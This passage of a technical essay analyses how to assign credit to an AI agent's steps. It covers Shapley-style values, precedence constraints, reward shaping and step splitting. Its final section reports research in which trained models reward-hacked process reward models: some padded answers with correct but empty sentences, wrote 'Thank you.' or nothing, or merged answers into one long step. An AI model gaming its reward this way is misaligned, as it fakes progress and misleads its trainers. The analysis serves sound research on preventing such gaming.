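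*An Axiomatic and Non-Cooperative Approach to the Multi-Step Shapley Value* (Li, Zheng and Li, 2021) extends the rule to any number of levels. At each level, the extended rule divides a unit's worth among its parts. Each part's surplus is then split equally among its own parts, and each of those shares is split equally at the next level down. The totals agree at every level, as with the Winter value. Suppose the read consists of two sentences, one of them idle, and the search, the other sentence and the edit are all necessary. The Winter value gives the useful sentence 1/4 and the idle one 0, whereas the multi-step value gives each sentence 1/8.

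### Averaging the contributions of partners

Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013), in *The Shapley-Solidarity Value for Games with a Coalition Structure*, look for a compromise. They agree that groups may support members who contribute nothing, and give the example of a child in a family, but they consider it unfair to pay such a member as much as a productive one. Their value keeps the Shapley value between unions and uses the solidarity value inside them. The solidarity value replaces a member's own marginal contribution to a set $S$ with the average over everyone in $S$:

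$$\Delta^{av}(w, S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \bigl[w(S) - w(S \setminus \{j\})\bigr]$$

Here $w$ is the internal game. A member's credit is the sum of these averages over all sets that include it, with the usual Shapley weights.

In the internal game for "locate" in "idle search", the search is worth 0, the read 1/2 and both together 1/2. The average contribution is 0 for the search alone, 1/2 for the read alone, and (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 for the pair. Each member appears in one single-member set and in the pair, both with weight 1/2. The search therefore gets (0 + 1/4)/2 = 1/8, and the read gets (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 3/8. The edit still gets 1/2, so the only change from the Owen value is that 1/8 moves from the read to the search.

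The null-step property fails again, but an axiom called equal average gains holds in its place. If each member of a union is equally likely to leave, the expected change in credit must be the same for all members, where a member that leaves loses all its credit. The search loses 1/8 whether it or the read leaves, so its average loss is 1/8. The read loses 3/8 if it leaves but gains 1/8 if the search leaves, because it no longer has to share. Its average loss is also 1/8.

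This value gives the search 1/8 because it is in the same subgoal as a useful read. A pointless repeated search would get the same, so the value does not single out sensible exploration that happened to find nothing. Casajus has a better reason for crediting a null player: two productive players may need that player to form a bloc. In an agent's run, however, removing a step that carries information between two others makes the run worse. Such a step is therefore not null if the worths are measured properly, and the Owen value already credits it.

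### Weighting subgoals by size

The remaining values change the division between unions. The weighted Shapley value gives each player a weight, and when all the players in a set $T$ are necessary, player $i$ gets $w_i / \sum_{j \in T} w_j$. Levy and McLean applied it to unions in 1989. If a union's weight is its number of members, then "locate" gets 2/3 and "repair" gets 1/3 in the "all needed" case. The search and the read split the 2/3 equally, so the result is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as under the plain Shapley value.

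Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga state the value's advantage as an axiom that all steps get the same credit if a run needs every one of them, however they are grouped. The value gives up symmetry across unions, because "locate" gets twice as much credit as "repair" for the same marginal contributions.

The motivation is the "right to talk" that a group's members lose when they bargain as one player. Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet, quoted in Kamijo's *A collective value* (2007), argued that when a player represents a city or a party, the size of its constituency is a natural weight. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga report that Kalai and Samet also proved a result that makes this choice less arbitrary. If the members of each union can achieve nothing unless all of them are present, the ordinary Shapley value over individuals gives each union the same total as size weights would. "All needed" meets this condition.

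Size weights reduce the Harsanyi paradox, in which joining forces makes the partners worse off, but they do not always remove it. Vidal-Puga uses a three-player economy from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis. When the partners can produce only 2 by themselves, joining slightly lowers their Owen values, but with size weights it raises each partner's value from about 1.14 to 1.17. Calvo and Gutiérrez give an example where the paradox remains, with four identical players who produce 2 alone, 4 in pairs, 5 in threes and 9 together. Each gets 2.25 without groups. If two of them join, each partner gets 2 under the Owen value and about 2.08 with size weights. Vidal-Puga proves that the paradox disappears for convex games, where a player never adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. Redundant steps violate that condition, as in "either suffices", where the read adds less once the search is present.

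The versions of Levy and McLean and of Vidal-Puga give an incomplete union different weights in the internal game. Levy and McLean keep the union's full weight. In "idle search", the read would then get 2/3 with or without the search, so the credits are (0, 2/3, 1/3) and the null-step property holds. Vidal-Puga reduces the weight to the number of members present. The read alone would then get 1/2, and adding the search's weight raises this to 2/3. The two calls share the gain of 1/6 equally, so the credits are (1/12, 7/12, 1/3), which violates the null-step property.

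To show that people without formal power can matter in politics, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga cite the Basque parliament elected in 2001, where a party with three seats joined the government although its votes could never turn a defeat into a victory. Calvo and Gutiérrez object that size should play no role between unions. If a necessary read and a necessary edit are separate subgoals weighted by size, the edit gets 1/2. Adding one idle search to the read's subgoal cuts the edit's share to 1/3, and a second cuts it to 1/4, although the edit is still just as necessary.

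Kamijo's collective value combines size weights with an equal split of the surplus. In "idle search" it gives each of the three calls 1/3, so a useless search gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug.

### The values compared

The table lists the credits in "idle search" in the order search, read, edit, and then the general properties of each value. With size weights, level agreement holds only if merging a union into a single step leaves its weight unchanged.

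| Value | Idle search | Conservation | Null step | Symmetry across unions | Level agreement | Reason for each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Aumann-Drèze | (0, 0, 0) | no | yes | yes | yes | gains from combining subgoals go to nobody |
| Banzhaf-Owen | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | no | yes | no | no | equal set weights distort totals both between unions and inside them |
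| Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | no | yes | yes | yes | equal set weights distort totals between unions |
| Two-step Shapley | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | yes | no | yes | yes | idle steps get an equal part of the surplus |
| Shapley-solidarity | (1/8, 3/8, 1/2) | yes | no | yes | yes | idle steps share in their partners' contributions |
| Levy-McLean, size weights | (0, 2/3, 1/3) | yes | yes | no | with fixed weights | larger unions get more for the same contribution |
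| Vidal-Puga | (1/12, 7/12, 1/3) | yes | no | no | with fixed weights | larger unions get more, and idle steps add to their size |
| Collective | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | yes | no | no | with fixed weights | larger unions get more, and idle steps get an equal part of the surplus |

The null-step property is the hardest one to justify giving up when crediting an agent's steps. The arguments for giving it up concern families, partners and voters, who have needs or can refuse to cooperate, but crediting a useless tool call only encourages more useless calls. Giving up conservation does less harm if a developer only wants to know how much one step mattered, since the Banzhaf-Owen value still measures this.

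### Broadcasting is an equal split

Suppose a training algorithm works out the right credit for each turn and then broadcasts it, giving every token in the turn that same credit. The turn is a union and the tokens are its members. If a turn of 50 tokens has a credit of 0.5, broadcasting gives each token 0.5, while an equal split gives each token 0.01. The two rules differ by a factor equal to the number of tokens in the turn, but both treat all tokens within the turn alike.

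Kamijo proves that the Shapley value between unions, followed by an equal split inside them, is the only rule that satisfies conservation, additivity, symmetry across unions and two other axioms. These require equal credit for all members of a union and a total of zero for a union that contributes nothing. The zero-total axiom denies credit to idle turns but not to idle tokens in a useful turn. Calvo and Gutiérrez give a three-player game in which one player adds nothing to any set and still gets 3/4, the same as its productive partner.

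If the agent restates the bug report before reading a necessary file, and the restatement has no effect on the outcome, broadcasting reinforces the restatement's tokens as strongly as the ones that name the file. In a turn with negative credit, it discourages harmless tokens along with the mistake. More accurate turn credits cannot correct this, because the error arises when the algorithm passes a turn's credit to its tokens.

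## Steps that happen in a fixed order

The Shapley and Owen values both average over joining orders, and in half of the orders for the bug fix, the edit comes before the read. Averaging over every order seems fair for business partners, who could have joined a venture in any order. But an agent's edit usually has to follow the read that showed the agent what to change, and a rule that ignores this bases part of the credit on runs that could not have happened.

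### Precedence constraints

Faigle and Kern (1992), in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, extend the Shapley value to players with a partial order, which fixes who comes first for some pairs and leaves the other pairs free. A joining order is admissible if every step joins after all the steps it depends on. The credit of step $i$ is its average marginal contribution over the set $\Pi_{\preceq}$ of admissible orders:

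$$\varphi_i^{\preceq}(v) = \frac{1}{|\Pi_{\preceq}|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi_{\preceq}} \bigl[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\bigr]$$

Each set $P_i^\pi$ of earlier steps includes everything its members depend on, so there is no need to define the value of an edit without the read it depends on.

Suppose the task also requires a release note describing the bug, and the agent can write it at any time. The run succeeds only if it includes the read, the edit and the note, and the edit has to follow the read. Three orders are admissible: note-read-edit, read-note-edit and read-edit-note. The edit completes the task in two of them and the note in one, so the read gets 0, the edit 2/3 and the note 1/3. The plain Shapley value would give each of them 1/3.

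Faigle and Kern keep conservation, the null-step property and linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity. They replace symmetry with hierarchical strength. Under this axiom, if success requires every step in a set $T$ and nothing else, the steps share the credit in proportion to the number of admissible orders in which each comes last among $T$. A step that must come before another member of $T$ never comes last, so it gets no credit. Lee and colleagues state this zero as an axiom, maximal support. The zero is hard to defend as a judgement of the read, which was as necessary as the edit. It makes more sense as a record of which step completed the task.

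Under this rule, adding an idle step can also change the credit other steps get. If the trajectory includes a call that prints a status summary, and that call must come after both the read and the note, there are five admissible orders, and the edit completes the task in four of them. The summary gets 0, but adding it raises the edit's credit from 2/3 to 4/5 and cuts the note's from 1/3 to 1/5. Counting only the orders of the three necessary steps would avoid this.

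*The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* shows that computing the value exactly under such constraints is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems, even when every worth is 0 or 1. Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022), in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, mention a partial order of 16 players with at least 1.5 million admissible orders. They also note that weighting these orders equally may not be the only sensible choice.

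### The prefix-difference lemma

A strictly sequential run is the extreme case. *SPRM*, a method for training process reward models from outcomes alone, treats the recorded order $1, 2, \dots, T$ as the only admissible one. Let $P_t$ be the set of the first $t$ steps, with $P_0$ empty. The lemma states that the credit of step $t$ is then the prefix difference

$$\varphi_t = v(P_t) - v(P_{t-1})$$

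The credit for step $t$ is its marginal contribution averaged over the admissible orders. Here there is only one such order, so the average has one term. In that order, the steps before $t$ are exactly those in $P_{t-1}$, and adding $t$ gives $P_t$, so the credit is $v(P_t) - v(P_{t-1})$.

Conservation still holds because the differences add up to $v(P_T) - v(P_0)$, the worth of the whole run. Additivity also holds, since the difference of a sum is the sum of the differences. The null-step property becomes what *SPRM* calls prefix dummy, under which a step gets zero if it changes nothing when added to the steps before it. This condition is weaker than changing nothing when added to any set of steps, so a zero is less informative to a developer. In "either suffices", a read that follows the search gets zero, although the agent would have needed the read if it had not searched.

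The symmetry axiom no longer holds. In "all needed", when worth is measured by deletion, the three calls have identical marginal contributions, but the edit gets a credit of 1 and the other two get 0 because the edit came last.

If only prefixes have a worth, the rule is unique even without symmetry. Suppose a game assigns worth 0 to prefixes that end before step $t$ and $\lambda$ to those that include it. Adding any other step leaves the worth unchanged, so that step gets zero credit, and conservation gives $\lambda$ to step $t$. Any worth function on prefixes is a sum of such games, one per step, so by additivity each step's credit is the worth of the prefix ending at that step minus the worth of the prefix just before it.

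The same axioms allow many more rules if every subset has a worth. In *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018) study additive, conserving rules that they call reasonable. When extra players never reduce the worth, such a rule keeps each player's credit between its smallest and largest marginal contribution. Every such rule is a weighted mixture of rules that each use a single joining order. The recorded order is only one of the $n!$ possible orders, so the reason to use it comes from how the agent worked, not from these axioms.

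### When subgoals change the credits

The Winter value also restricts joining orders, by keeping the steps of each unit together. Suppose we impose both restrictions on a sequential run, and that every subgoal, tool call and sentence occupies an unbroken stretch of the log. The recorded order already keeps every unit together, so it is the only order that meets both restrictions. The credits are the prefix differences, whichever levels the developer records. A unit that runs from step $a$ to step $b$ gets

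$$\sum_{t=a}^{b} \bigl[v(P_t) - v(P_{t-1})\bigr] = v(P_b) - v(P_{a-1})$$

which is also what it would get as a single step. Level agreement therefore holds without any grouping rule. Earlier, four ways of recording the same four-sentence bug fix produced four different sets of credits. With the recorded order fixed, all four give 1 to the edit and 0 to the rest, and the choice between the Shapley, Owen and Winter values no longer matters.

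Subgoals can also interleave. Suppose the agent searches, makes a trial edit, reads another file and edits again. The trial edit falls between the two "locate" steps, so no order can both keep those steps together and match the recorded order. The credits are undefined because there are no orders to average over.

The developer can cut the subgoals into unbroken pieces, which leads back to prefix differences, or replace the recorded order with the actual dependencies between steps. If the read did not depend on the trial edit, the order search, read, edit, edit is admissible, which solves the problem. But if the agent learned which file to read from an error message produced by the trial edit, each subgoal depends on the other and no order works. A suitable order exists exactly when the dependencies among sibling units contain no cycles at any level. The developer can then sort the subgoals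 first, then the calls inside each subgoal, and so on at each lower level.

Grouping can therefore change the credits only where the order is partial, as with parallel tool calls. Two calls issued at the same moment cannot have used each other's results, so a log with start and finish times shows at least some of the calls that could have run in a different order. Suppose a helper agent writes the release note while the main agent searches, reads and edits, in that order, and the run needs all four calls. The note could come before, between or after the other three calls, which gives four possible orders.

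| Grouping | Admissible orders | Credit for (search, read, edit, note) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | (0, 0, 3/4, 1/4) |
| Search and read form "locate" | 3 | (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3) |
| "Locate" and the edit form a larger unit, "fix" | 2 | (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) |

The note comes last in exactly one order, with or without grouping. Without grouping, its credit is low only because the other branch took three calls. Grouping those calls into one unit makes the two branches count equally, as the Owen value does for subgoals. The calls inside "fix" still have only one possible order, so grouping does not increase the credit for the search or the read.

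### Rules for partly ordered steps

*Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* combines nesting and order in one rule. It values the nodes of a graph used as training data and arranges the players in a tree. Each player heads a group made up of itself and its descendants. Players may join only in orders that keep every group together and place every head before its descendants. The paper proves that a depth-first walk, which finishes one branch before starting the next, produces exactly these orders, so a program can sample them by shuffling each player's children.

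The researchers tested the rule by removing the highest-valued nodes and measuring how far accuracy fell for a model trained on the remaining graph. On Cora and Amazon-Photo, two of the paper's six benchmark datasets, accuracy fell further when the nodes were chosen by the full rule than by versions with only the nesting or only the order restriction. This is some evidence that the two restrictions carry different information, though the test was on graphs rather than agents.

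The tree suits an agent that delegates work, because the message with the instructions comes before everything the helper does. It is less suited to a search followed by a read, because siblings can join in any order. To save computation, the paper also assumes that the last children to join contribute nothing. That is often nearly true of a node's many similar neighbours, but it would be risky to assume for agents, because an agent's last call may be the one that completes the fix.

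Lee and colleagues' priority-aware Shapley value allows any partial order and has no groups. It gives each step a positive weight $\lambda_i$, which makes some admissible orders more likely than others:

$$p(\pi) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|\max(S_t)|}{\sum_{k \in \max(S_t)} \lambda_k}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the step that joins at position $t$, $S_t$ contains the first $t$ steps, and $\max(S_t)$ contains the steps in $S_t$ that no other step in $S_t$ depends on. A step with a larger weight is likely to join later. With equal weights, every factor is 1, which gives Faigle and Kern's value. In the example with the search, read, edit and note, doubling the note's weight raises its credit from 1/4 to 3/7.

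The weights are meant to express trust or risk, for example by valuing a possibly copied piece of data only after the more trusted ones have joined. A developer rarely has a comparable reason to favour one tool call over another, so equal weights are a sensible default. Lee and colleagues also suggest varying one weight at a time to see which credits change, which is more useful here. A credit that changes a lot depends on an ordering that the run left open.

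### Temporal-difference errors

Reinforcement learning has long used prefix differences under another name. Let $s_t$ be the state after step $t$, $r_t$ the reward for that step, $V$ a value function, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The temporal-difference error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

Suppose there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and the only reward is the outcome $R$, given at the last step. For every earlier step, $\delta_t$ is the change in value. The value after the run ends is 0, so the last error is $R - V(s_{T-1})$. In the bug fix, the values before the three calls are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, and the outcome is a success ($R = 1$). The errors are therefore 0.3, 0 and 0.1, the same as the credits from continuation values.

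If $V$ is the true continuation value, averaging $\delta_t$ over the environment's possible responses gives the action's advantage in that state. The lemma therefore connects cooperative game theory to the advantage, which many training algorithms already try to estimate.

### Potential-based shaping and policy invariance

Adding rewards for individual steps can change what an agent learns to do. For example, an agent that gets a bonus whenever it opens the right file may learn to open and close that file repeatedly. The intuition for a remedy, given in lecture slides from Brown University (2024), is that without discounting, the added rewards should sum to zero around any loop that returns to the same state.

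Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, achieve this with a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state. The added reward for moving from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ is

$$F_t = \gamma\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

Over a whole run, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The agent cannot affect $\Phi(s_0)$, but it can affect where the run ends. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the remaining term can therefore bias training. Suppose a developer uses a progress score as the potential and leaves it in place at the end. A run that always fails with a final score of 0.9 then beats one that succeeds half the time with a final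 score of 0.2, by 0.9 to 0.7 when $\gamma = 1$.

The remedy is to set the potential of every final state to 0. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits this idea to Grześ. For an agent, the final states have to include those where a run hits a step limit. If success is the only other reward, all failed runs from the same start then get the same total, however close they came to succeeding.

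The proof of policy invariance follows from the telescoping sum. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. Applying the sum from $s$ onwards, with a final potential of 0, gives

$$Q^\pi_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted number does not depend on the action, so the differences between actions stay the same for every policy. Shaping therefore does not change whether any action improves on a policy, so the set of optimal policies stays the same. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the ranking of all other policies is also unchanged.

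*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the potential can also depend on the whole history, which suits an agent whose state includes its transcript. Ng and his co-authors also prove that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

Two conditions are easy to overlook. The first is that the difference in potential must be discounted. A decomposition in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) implies that the plain difference $\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$ equals the shaping reward plus $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s_t)$. With $\gamma < 1$ and a positive potential, plain differences therefore give the agent a little extra reward for every step it spends in a promising state. The second condition is that the potential must stay fixed. *A Unified Framework for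 Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) limits the classical guarantee to fixed potentials, but a learned value function usually changes throughout training.

### Conservation is a different demand

The next table uses continuation values as the potential for two runs that start at 0.6. The successful run has the values given above. In the failed run, the value drops to 0.4 after the search and 0.2 after the read. The final potential is 0 for both runs, and $\gamma = 1$.

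| | Search | Read | Edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, shaping rewards alone | 0.3 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Success, with the outcome reward | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Failure, shaping rewards alone | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Failure, with the outcome reward | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The shaping rewards alone total −0.6 in both runs, so they do not divide the outcome among the steps. Policy invariance requires this total to be the same for success and failure. Adding the outcome reward to the last step turns the numbers into prefix differences, which sum to the outcome minus its starting value.

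A policy-invariant reward can also be a poor guide to individual steps. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* analyzes a navigation task with lava, where the potential is minus the scaled distance to the goal. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because ending the run resets the potential from −0.5 to 0. Reaching the goal is still the better policy under the task reward, but using the shaping rewards as credit would rank the step into the lava above the step forward.

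Conservation does not guarantee that training will favour the right action. Suppose a run's outcome is divided equally among all its steps, which conserves it. Suppose also that the training algorithm gives each action the sum of the credits from its own step to the end, as the process-reward version of GRPO does with its step scores. After two steps, an agent can finish in one more step with an 80% chance of success, or in six more with a 70% chance. The expected credit from that point on is 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.27 for the short route and 0.7 × 6/8 ≈ 0.53 for the long one, so training would favour the slower and less reliable route.

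Summing over the whole run would give 0.8 and 0.7, which is the right ranking. Leaving out the rewards of earlier steps is harmless only if later actions cannot change them, and here every additional step reduces the share of the first two steps. Owen credits have the same weakness, since the unnecessary read in "either suffices" cuts the search's credit from 1/2 to 1/4. A prefix difference depends only on the states before and after the step, so later actions cannot change it.

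### Reweighting advantages

The shaping theorem does not cover methods that multiply advantages by credit weights instead of adding rewards. Its proof works because shaping subtracts the same number from every action's value in a state, whereas multiplication changes the differences between actions if the weights differ.

The problem is greatest when a weight depends on later steps, because it can then vary with the outcome. If $w$ is the weight and $A$ the advantage of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the average update signal is

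$$\mathbb{E}[wA \mid s,a] = \mathbb{E}[w \mid s,a]\;\mathbb{E}[A \mid s,a] + \text{Cov}(w, A \mid s,a)$$

The covariance can reverse the sign. Suppose an agent starts half its runs with a search and half with a read, and the advantage is the outcome minus the average success rate of 0.65. Successful runs that start with a search contain several other useful steps, so the search gets a weight of only 1/4 in those runs, but it gets a weight of 1 when the run fails. The read gets a weight of 1 in successful runs and 1/4 in failed ones.

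| First call | Success rate | Weight after success | Weight after failure | Average advantage | Average weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Read | 0.5 | 1 | 1/4 | −0.15 | 0.09 |

Training would make the search less likely, even though searching leads to success more often. Requiring the weights in each run to average 1 would not prevent this, because the weights on the other steps could make up the difference.

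*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that a potential that depends on the action shifts each action's value by a different amount, so the agent has to correct for this by adding the potential back when it chooses an action. This works because the agent knows the shift at that point. It would not yet know a weight that depends on the rest of the run, and such a weight multiplies the advantage rather than shifting it.

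Weights are much safer if they are positive and depend only on what happened before the action. All actions in a state then share the same weight, which changes how fast the agent learns there but not which actions it favours. But a language model uses the same parameters in every state, so larger weights in some states can still affect what it learns in others.

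## Splitting, merging and padding steps

An agent decides how many steps to take. It can raise the count by splitting a useful step into pieces, such as making a change in five edits instead of one. It can also pad, or add steps that contribute nothing, such as restating the bug report before every tool call. If the reward depends on the number of steps, training will push that number up or down whether or not the work improves.

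### Split invariance

A credit rule is split invariant if cutting one step into several gives the new steps the same total credit as the original and leaves every other step's credit unchanged. To test this on "all needed", suppose the agent fixes the bug with two necessary edits instead of one.

| How the agent makes the change | Shapley, "locate" | Shapley, edits | Owen, "locate" | Owen, edits |
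|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two edits in one subgoal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two edits, each its own subgoal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Under the Shapley value, each of the four calls gets 1/4, so the total for "locate" falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The Owen value leaves it at 1/2, because the two edits only divide the credit "repair" already had. But if each edit counts as a subgoal, the three necessary subgoals get 1/3 each, and "locate" falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Under the Owen value, credit therefore still depends on how the work is split, but at the level of subgoals, and adding a level above them would only move the problem up again.

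Any rule that conserves the total and treats like steps alike gives each of $n$ necessary steps $1/n$ of the total. If the agent splits one of them in two, the pieces together get $2/(n+1)$, which is more than $1/n$ whenever $n \ge 2$. If the steps share a penalty instead of a reward, the pieces together get more of the blame than the original step did.

Splitting a step can change the other steps' credit without changing its own total. In "either suffices", suppose the search is split into two searches that are useful only together. Their combined Shapley credit stays at 1/6, but the read's credit rises from 1/6 to 1/4 and the edit's falls from 2/3 to 7/12.

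Padding is easier to prevent, at least in theory. The Shapley and Owen values both give a null step zero credit and leave the credit of other steps unchanged. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga state this for whole subgoals as independence of null coalitions, which means that removing a subgoal made entirely of null steps doesn't change the credit of any other step. Size-weighted values also satisfy that axiom, but adding a null step to a useful subgoal still raises the subgoal's share. All of this assumes that the worths are measured correctly.

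### What merging and splitting rules cannot combine

Economists have studied the same problem for firms that merge or break up. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, call a rule splitting-proof if no player gains by splitting into smaller ones, and merging-proof if no group gains by merging into one. Two of their games show that the Shapley value is neither, and we can apply these games to agents by treating the players as identical calls and a coalition's worth as the number of tests its calls pass.

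In the first game, any one call passes 1 test, any two together pass 3, any three pass 6 and all four pass 9. Each call gets 2.25 in credit, so two of them get 4.5. They would get about 4.67 as a single call, so merging them increases their credit. In the second game, any one call passes 1 test, any two together pass 2 and all three pass 6. Two calls get 4 in total but would get only 3.5 as a single call, so a step gains credit here by being split in two.

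Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, give a condition that fits both games. They study payments for training data, where a seller could divide its data among subsidiaries, and call this a shell company attack. Let $d(s)$ be the expected gain in worth when one more random data point joins $s$ others. Splitting a group raises its expected total if

$$d(s+2) - 2\,d(s+1) + d(s) > 0$$

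In the game where splitting pays, this expression equals 3. In the game where merging pays, it equals 0 and then −1.

Their remedy is to give each group the sum of its members' individual Shapley values. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies group versions of the four Shapley axioms and keeps a group's credit the same however the other players are grouped. The remedy works for data because a data point is a fixed smallest unit, but an agent has no such unit because it also chooses how many tokens to write. In "all needed", the rule gives "locate" 2/3 wherever the subgoal boundaries lie, but only 1/2 if the agent splits the edit in two. The Owen value keeps a subgoal's credit the same when steps inside other subgoals are split, but not when the subgoal boundaries move.

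Knudsen and Østerdal also prove that no conserving rule that ignores players' names is both merging-proof and splitting-proof. Their proof needs only one small game, in which calls A and B each pass 1 test alone and C passes 2. A and B together pass 4, C with either of them passes 3, and all three pass 6.

Suppose a rule had both properties, so that merging never changed a group's total. If A and B merge, the result is a call that passes 4 tests and a call that passes 2, with 6 in total. Merging two of three identical calls that pass 2 tests each produces the same game. Each of those three must get 2, so C gets 2, and A and B get 2 each. If B and C merge instead, the result is a call that passes 3 tests and a call that passes 1, again with 6 in total. This game also results from merging three of four identical calls that pass 1 test each, except that all four together pass 6. Each of the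 four must get 1.5, so A gets 1.5, which contradicts the 2 it got before.

A rule can have either property without the other. An equal split is merging-proof because it rewards extra steps. Knudsen and Østerdal's example of a splitting-proof rule gives the whole total to whichever players are worth most alone. This doesn't help in "all needed", where all three calls are worth 0 alone, so they tie and the rule becomes an equal split.

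Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, considers a weaker requirement called collusion neutrality. It requires the total credit of two players to stay the same when they act as one, but lets other players' credits change. Even so, no rule can satisfy collusion neutrality, conservation and the null-step property together. The Banzhaf value satisfies collusion neutrality but not conservation. In "all needed", splitting the edit in two leaves the two edits with a combined Banzhaf credit of 1/4, as before, but halves the search's credit to 1/8.

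Van den Brink shows that if linearity replaces the null-step property, the only rules left divide the total by fixed weights that don't depend on the game. Sharing the outcome in proportion to token counts is close to this. Splitting a step then doesn't increase its total credit, but a long useless step gets more credit than a short useful one.

### Prefix differences under a cut

Van den Brink's conflict disappears when the players form a network without cycles and only connected sets can cooperate. A sequential run is one such network, a line in which each step connects to the next. One family of rules for these networks gives each player the value it adds to the players below it. When the last step is at the top of the line, this value is the prefix difference.

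Prefix differences are split invariant because the credits of a step's pieces add up to the credit of the whole step, which is also why prefix differences have level agreement. Splitting a step doesn't change the credit of other steps, because the values at the old boundaries stay the same. In the run with continuation values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 before the three calls, the edit had a credit of 0.1. If the first half of the edit breaks the build and lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.7, the halves get −0.2 and 0.3, which still total 0.1.

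Splitting a step must leave the states at its boundaries unchanged. An extra turn may use up part of a turn limit or fill the model's context, which changes later values. With a discount factor below 1, extra steps also shrink later rewards. If each step's credit is broadcast to all its tokens, splitting a step with a credit of 0.1 into two steps with 0.05 each halves every token's update.

### Models that learned to pad

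Most process reward models judge whether a step is correct, not whether it changed anything. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) used such scores to train small models to answer questions about a passage of text. When the answer was right, each sentence of the model's reasoning earned +1 if a checking model found that the passage supported it, and −1 otherwise. The models began writing sentences that were correct but added no information, which is a form of reward hacking because it raised their reward without making them better at the task.

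Nie and colleagues added a redundancy penalty. A second model finds the earlier sentence most similar to each new one. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the new sentence is correct, its reward falls by 0.2 for every time the reasoning has returned to that earlier sentence, reaching zero at the fifth return. In the smallest DeepSeek model they tested, removing this penalty lowered average answer accuracy from 62.3 to 61.1 and the share of faithful answers from 79.8% to 77.9%. Removing a cruder penalty on repeated word sequences had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 54.7. Literal repetition may therefore have been the larger problem. Both penalties would miss an unhelpful sentence on a new subject.

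Training one model with the full method took 29.3 GPU hours, compared with 35.6 for ordinary GRPO, because the shorter answers saved more time than the extra checking added.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the way training combines step scores. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by the sum of rewards from that step on. Suppose a process reward model gives a sensible planning sentence 0.6 and a wrong edit −0.4. The sum is 0.2, and three more planning sentences raise it to 2.0, although the bug is still there. The minimum stays at −0.4. Cheng and colleagues therefore give the worst score to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to the steps after it. In practice they approximate this by reweighting the scores $r_i$:

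$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

As $T$ approaches 0, only the worst step keeps its reward. They used $T = 0.1$.

With sums, training on maths problems collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30 on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. With minimums and no verified answers, it averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on verified answers alone. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. One benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points gained over training on verified answers alone, so this gain is less convincing than the collapse under summation.

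The title is too broad, however. Padding can raise the total when each score rates a step by itself, but it cannot raise the total of prefix differences, because they add up to the final value minus the starting value.

Taking the minimum step reward creates the opposite incentive, to use fewer steps, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. In Cheng and colleagues' runs without verified answers, reward hacking returned at around training step 270. The model wrote "Thank you." or nothing, and the process reward model scored this highly because it reads from left to right and could not take into account that no solution would follow. Another version subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts from every step. When that average is positive, an answer with nine steps loses three times as much as one with three. The model learned to put its whole answer into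 one very long step.

### Three remedies and their costs

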